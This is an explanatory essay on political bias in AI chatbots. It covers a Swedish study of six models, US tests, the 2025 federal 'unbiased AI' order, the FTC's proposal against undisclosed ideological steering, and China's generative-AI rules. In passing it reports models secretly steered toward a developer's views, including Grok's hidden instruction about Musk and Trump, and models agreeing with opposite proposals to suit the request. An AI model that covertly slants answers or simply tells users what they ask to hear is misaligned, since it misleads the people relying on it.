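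With the neutral version, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and on 50 it wrote purely supportive text most of the time. Grok also stood out on migration, crime and gender. For example, it tended to support requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged almost exactly 0. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this to Musk's wish for a model closer to his own views.

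Supportive text doesn't always reveal a political lean, though. The paper's example of a neutral request is to write an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites a supportive answer. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). These proposals point in opposite political directions, so the models seem to have been going along with the request.

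All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant. The scoring may also have favored parties that answered mildly. Parties could score −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal, but not 0. A model that wrote balanced text about every proposal would score 0 throughout, so the closest party would be whichever one most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the "completely" options, whatever its politics.

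American tests make OpenAI's models look much less neutral. In Convovo's test of the 2026 US elections, GPT-6.1 Sol favoured Democrats almost as strongly as Grok favoured Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues also cite IssueBench, a US study with a similar design to their own, in which every model was closer to the Democrats. Several differences could explain this:

- **Model version:** the Swedish study used the model that OpenAI labelled "GPT Chat Latest" in the summer of 2026, not GPT-6.1 Sol. Companies change their models often, and a label like this can refer to a different model a month later.
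- **Country:** Sweden has higher taxes and more generous welfare than the US, so an essay in favour of public healthcare may be in the middle of Swedish politics but on the left of American politics. The US also has only two main parties, so even a slight lean puts a model closer to one of them.
- **Task:** Convovo told models to name one candidate and not to hedge, while someone writing an essay can discuss both sides.
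- **Scoring:** the Swedish study counted balanced text as neutral, but a model that has to name a candidate can be neutral only by refusing or by choosing each party about equally often.

Forcing a model to choose can make a slight lean look like a strong one. If a model gives the Democrat a 55% chance of being the better answer in every race and always produces its most likely answer, it will name the Democrat every time. In an essay, the same lean might add only a sentence or two to one side.

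Differences in task and scoring probably explain much of the gap between the Swedish study's results and Convovo's. They explain the gap with IssueBench less easily, because the Swedish study took its writing tasks from IssueBench and used the same kind of classification. The country and the model versions are more likely causes of that gap. To separate these causes, researchers could have one version of a model both write essays and name a party, in both countries. They should also include some earlier conversation with the user, which the Swedish study left out, because models often change their political answers when given information about the user.

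## Can a government define which answers are accurate?

OpenAI and Anthropic each defined neutrality for their own models. The US government has had its own definition since July 2025, which it applies to the models it buys. A year later, a federal agency proposed a related rule for models that companies sell to the public.

### Models that the government buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply them.

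The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model asked whether the death penalty deters murder could comply by answering that nobody knows.

The second is "ideological neutrality". Models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers. The order makes an exception for judgements that the user prompts or that are "readily accessible" to the user.

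Under the first half of the exception, an official can ask for a speech defending a tax cut and get one. The second half is vaguer because Vought doesn't explain what "readily accessible" means. A developer that published a partisan system prompt could argue that the prompt qualifies, even if hardly any users read it.

The word "intentionally" also excludes political lean that nobody chose. Much of the lean that researchers measure is probably of this kind, coming from training text and raters' preferences.

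The order also names ideas that the administration objects to. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two digital rights groups and a third, EFF, quotes the list: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Researchers can test whether unconscious bias affects people's decisions, but whether a racial gap in prison sentences counts as "systemic racism" depends partly on how someone defines the term. If there were good evidence of unconscious bias in some setting, the first principle would require a model to report it, even though the order treats the idea as ideology. Vought's memo doesn't repeat the list, which makes this conflict easier for agencies to avoid.

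Every vendor has to give the agency a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, guides for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can also ask about:

- training steps that affect factual accuracy
- system prompts, especially for questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answer that filters block
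- the vendor's own tests for political bias, such as paired prompts from opposing sides
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government
- changes made by a reseller

Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

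Vought sets no passing score for bias and doesn't choose a test. This gives agencies flexibility, but two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An agency that relied only on paired prompts would test the second principle but not the first.

### Models that companies sell to the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in July 2026 the agency proposed to apply it to AI companies that hide an ideological aim. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

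1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect answers that no undisclosed ideological objective has distorted.
3. A company that secretly steers answers towards such an objective misleads consumers about something that matters to them, which is deception under Section 5.
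4. A company's motive is no defence, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.
5. A state law that requires a company to deceive consumers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts (overrides) it.

The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, don't count. A company can also avoid liability by being open about its aims, but a sentence "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

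The fifth step responds to a December 2025 order in which Trump told the FTC to explain how Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In announcing the proposal, the FTC names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that appears to force companies to alter their models' output to suit the state's ideology (FTC, 2026).

Colorado had already replaced that law, which gave AI companies a broad duty to avoid outputs that could put some groups at a disadvantage. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 26-189, replaced it on May 14, 2026, with compliance required from January 1, 2027. The FTC's proposal acknowledges the change but objects to the new law too. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC objects because AI companies can be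 liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of their products, which might tempt the companies to make answers more equitable but less accurate.

Neither the proposal nor the Colorado law was in its final form by autumn. At the end of August, the official record for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as proposed. xAI had sued over Colorado's original law in April, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that enforcement was suspended. Colorado's attorney general planned an October 26 hearing on detailed rules. Business groups have since pressed for changes to the draft rules, partly because they would have little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

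### Why hidden steering might deserve a rule

The best argument for the FTC's proposal is that users can't see how a developer trained a model. They can tell if a chatbot is slow or rude, but not whether its developer rewarded it for leaving out certain studies. If the chatbot emphasizes facts selectively, users could check every sentence and find nothing false.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticises most of the proposal but accepts that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a developer has designed it to pursue aims very different from those they would expect. Sayyed also agrees that a company's motive is irrelevant to whether it deceived anyone, and that it makes sense to separate deliberate steering from hallucinations.

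The proposal would still allow a company to sell a socialist or conservative chatbot, as long as the company was open about the chatbot's politics.

A rule against undisclosed aims, if applied evenly, would cover hidden steering by either side. It would fit Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump at least as well as the FTC's example about historical injustices.

### Objections from several directions

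Sayyed doubts the first two steps. The FTC relies partly on slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "truth-seeking AI companion" and "Like an expert in your pocket". American law usually treats such phrases as puffery, vague boasts that ordinary people don't take literally. The FTC also cites a figure that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them. The FTC could survey people about this, as it has in other cases about implied claims.

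Its evidence that companies do this kind of steering is also thin. According to Sayyed, it consists of one news article about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

The proposal is also one-sided. Its examples of hidden aims include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts some safety refusals and limits meant to protect cybersecurity. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety rule can also steer users away from their goals. He would require disclosure in both cases or neither, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. I find this objection the most convincing but also the easiest to address, because the FTC could add right-leaning examples and state one test for all of them.

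In a joint letter (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026), the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia object that the proposal is based on a false premise, because developers shape AI models at every stage and so the models aren't neutral to begin with. They add that consumers probably expect a product to obey the law, so adjusting a hiring tool to stop it rejecting older applicants deceives nobody.

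Their description of training is right, but it doesn't fully answer the FTC. A company can add a hidden aim to a model that was never neutral, just as a biased newspaper can still take a secret payment for a story. Their point about hiring tools is better, because it concerns what customers expect.

The attorneys general also argue that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law preempts a state law. Sayyed adds that federal law and Colorado's law may not conflict. Deception is a mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does, so a company could adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law, disclose the adjustment, and obey both governments. Arnold & Porter suggest the possible reply that laws like Colorado's push companies into adjustments that are hard to disclose fully.

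The free speech objection goes further, since better evidence and fairer examples wouldn't answer it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, with an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection. TechFreedom, a think tank, makes the same comparison with encyclopedias and cable news, which also promise fairness.

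The comparison is imperfect because anyone can read a whole newspaper and criticize it in public, whereas a chatbot writes a different answer for each user and usually nobody else sees it. That makes hidden steering harder to detect, which is a reason to want disclosure, but it doesn't make a government agency a better judge of what is true. As the three groups warn, a future FTC could use the same power against what models write about climate science, vaccines or American history. To prove that a claim of accuracy was misleading, the FTC would often have to decide which answers were accurate, although it would probably say that it was regulating misleading sales claims rather than opinions.

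Some of the critics share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state rules and counts more than 1,800 AI-related laws pending across the country. It calls for Congress to set a national framework and rejects what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. The Cato Institute agrees that state laws raise free speech problems but wants the FTC to limit its own power. These groups' opposition deserves some extra weight because the proposal would help remove laws they dislike.

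Sayyed suggests limiting the rule to things someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or excluded data as promised. A request for marriage advice or a persuasive essay has no single accurate answer for the FTC to find. The narrower rule would leave out value judgements, but some disputes about factual accuracy would remain.

### Accurate about what?

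The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) disputes the idea that correcting a model for bias makes it less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, it accuses the FTC of treating every such correction as ideological. That probably overstates the FTC's position, which concerns undisclosed steering, but the point about accuracy is important. The attorneys general mention a genetics tool that was less accurate for non-white patients because its training data lacked racial diversity. Correcting this would make the tool more accurate.

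Crime records are a harder case. If 10% of people in each of two groups of 10,000 commit one offence, but police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily, they will detect more of that group's offences.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Share of offences that police detect | 60% | 30% |
| People with an arrest record | 600 (6%) | 300 (3%) |

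A model trained on these records will learn rates of 6% and 3%. Those figures are exactly right for a user who asks how often police arrest people in each group. But they are wrong if a landlord asks how likely people in each group are to offend, because they are too low for both groups and make Group A look twice as likely to offend when the two groups are equally likely.

Suppose the developer corrects the model by dividing each recorded rate by the share of offences that police detect:

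- **Group A:** 6% ÷ 0.6 = 10%
- **Group B:** 3% ÷ 0.3 = 10%

The corrected model is right about offending, but its 10% figure would be wrong as an arrest rate. Whether the developer has suppressed or improved accuracy therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Public Knowledge and the other groups write that accuracy is easy to understand where there is labelled data and a clear "ground truth", as in medical diagnosis. In this example every label is correct, but the labels record arrests, and the landlord is asking about something else.

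The correction also needs evidence, because the records alone can't show how many offences police missed. The same records would result if police had detected 60% of offences in both groups and the true rates were 10% for Group A and 5% for Group B (3% ÷ 0.6). In that case, a developer who assumed a 30% detection rate for Group B would report 10%, double the true figure, and wrongly show the two groups as equal.

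Using the records unadjusted also requires an assumption. Anyone who reads 6% and 3% as proof that Group A offends twice as often is assuming that police detect the same share of offences in both groups, while anyone who insists that the groups offend equally is assuming that police detect different shares. Surveys of crime victims, or anonymous surveys about people's own offences, could help show which assumption is closer to the truth, though both kinds of survey have errors.

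This example supports part of the FTC's case. A developer misleads its customers if it makes the two rates equal because that seems fairer, without any evidence about detection, and then presents the result as an estimate of offending. But the example also shows that a regulator can't enforce a rule against altering "truthful outputs" by comparing a model's answers with its training data. The regulator would have to know what the user was asking and how good the evidence for the correction was. A model could avoid most of this problem by giving both figures and explaining how the developer estimated the second.

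### China's openly stated values

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The official list of twelve core values includes democracy, freedom and equality as well as patriotism. People elsewhere endorse many of the same words, so a developer has to know what the Chinese government means by them.

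The same measures also require developers to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their models generate. The two duties are compatible on most subjects, such as chemistry or cooking. They conflict on subjects like the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, because Chinese censors have suppressed accurate accounts of it for decades. On those subjects, a developer who wants to stay in business will put complying with censorship ahead of accuracy.

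A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 includes a test of which questions a model refuses. Developers need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

The American measures are much milder than China's. The executive order covers only what the government buys, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The FTC's proposal would cover private products, but a company could keep its slant by disclosing it, whereas a Chinese company can't make a forbidden answer legal by adding a disclaimer. A company could also challenge the FTC in court.

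Still, officials in both countries have written down ideas that they want models to favour or avoid. China's rules state the values openly. The American order lists ideas to avoid but describes its own standard as truth and neutrality, which makes the value judgement harder to see.

Political pressure might also affect models built elsewhere, and may be one reason Google's chatbot refused most Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin. Vought's memo includes an item that would help in such cases, because if vendors have to disclose the changes they made to satisfy other governments, a buyer can learn which subjects to test and compare the model's answers on them with independent evidence.
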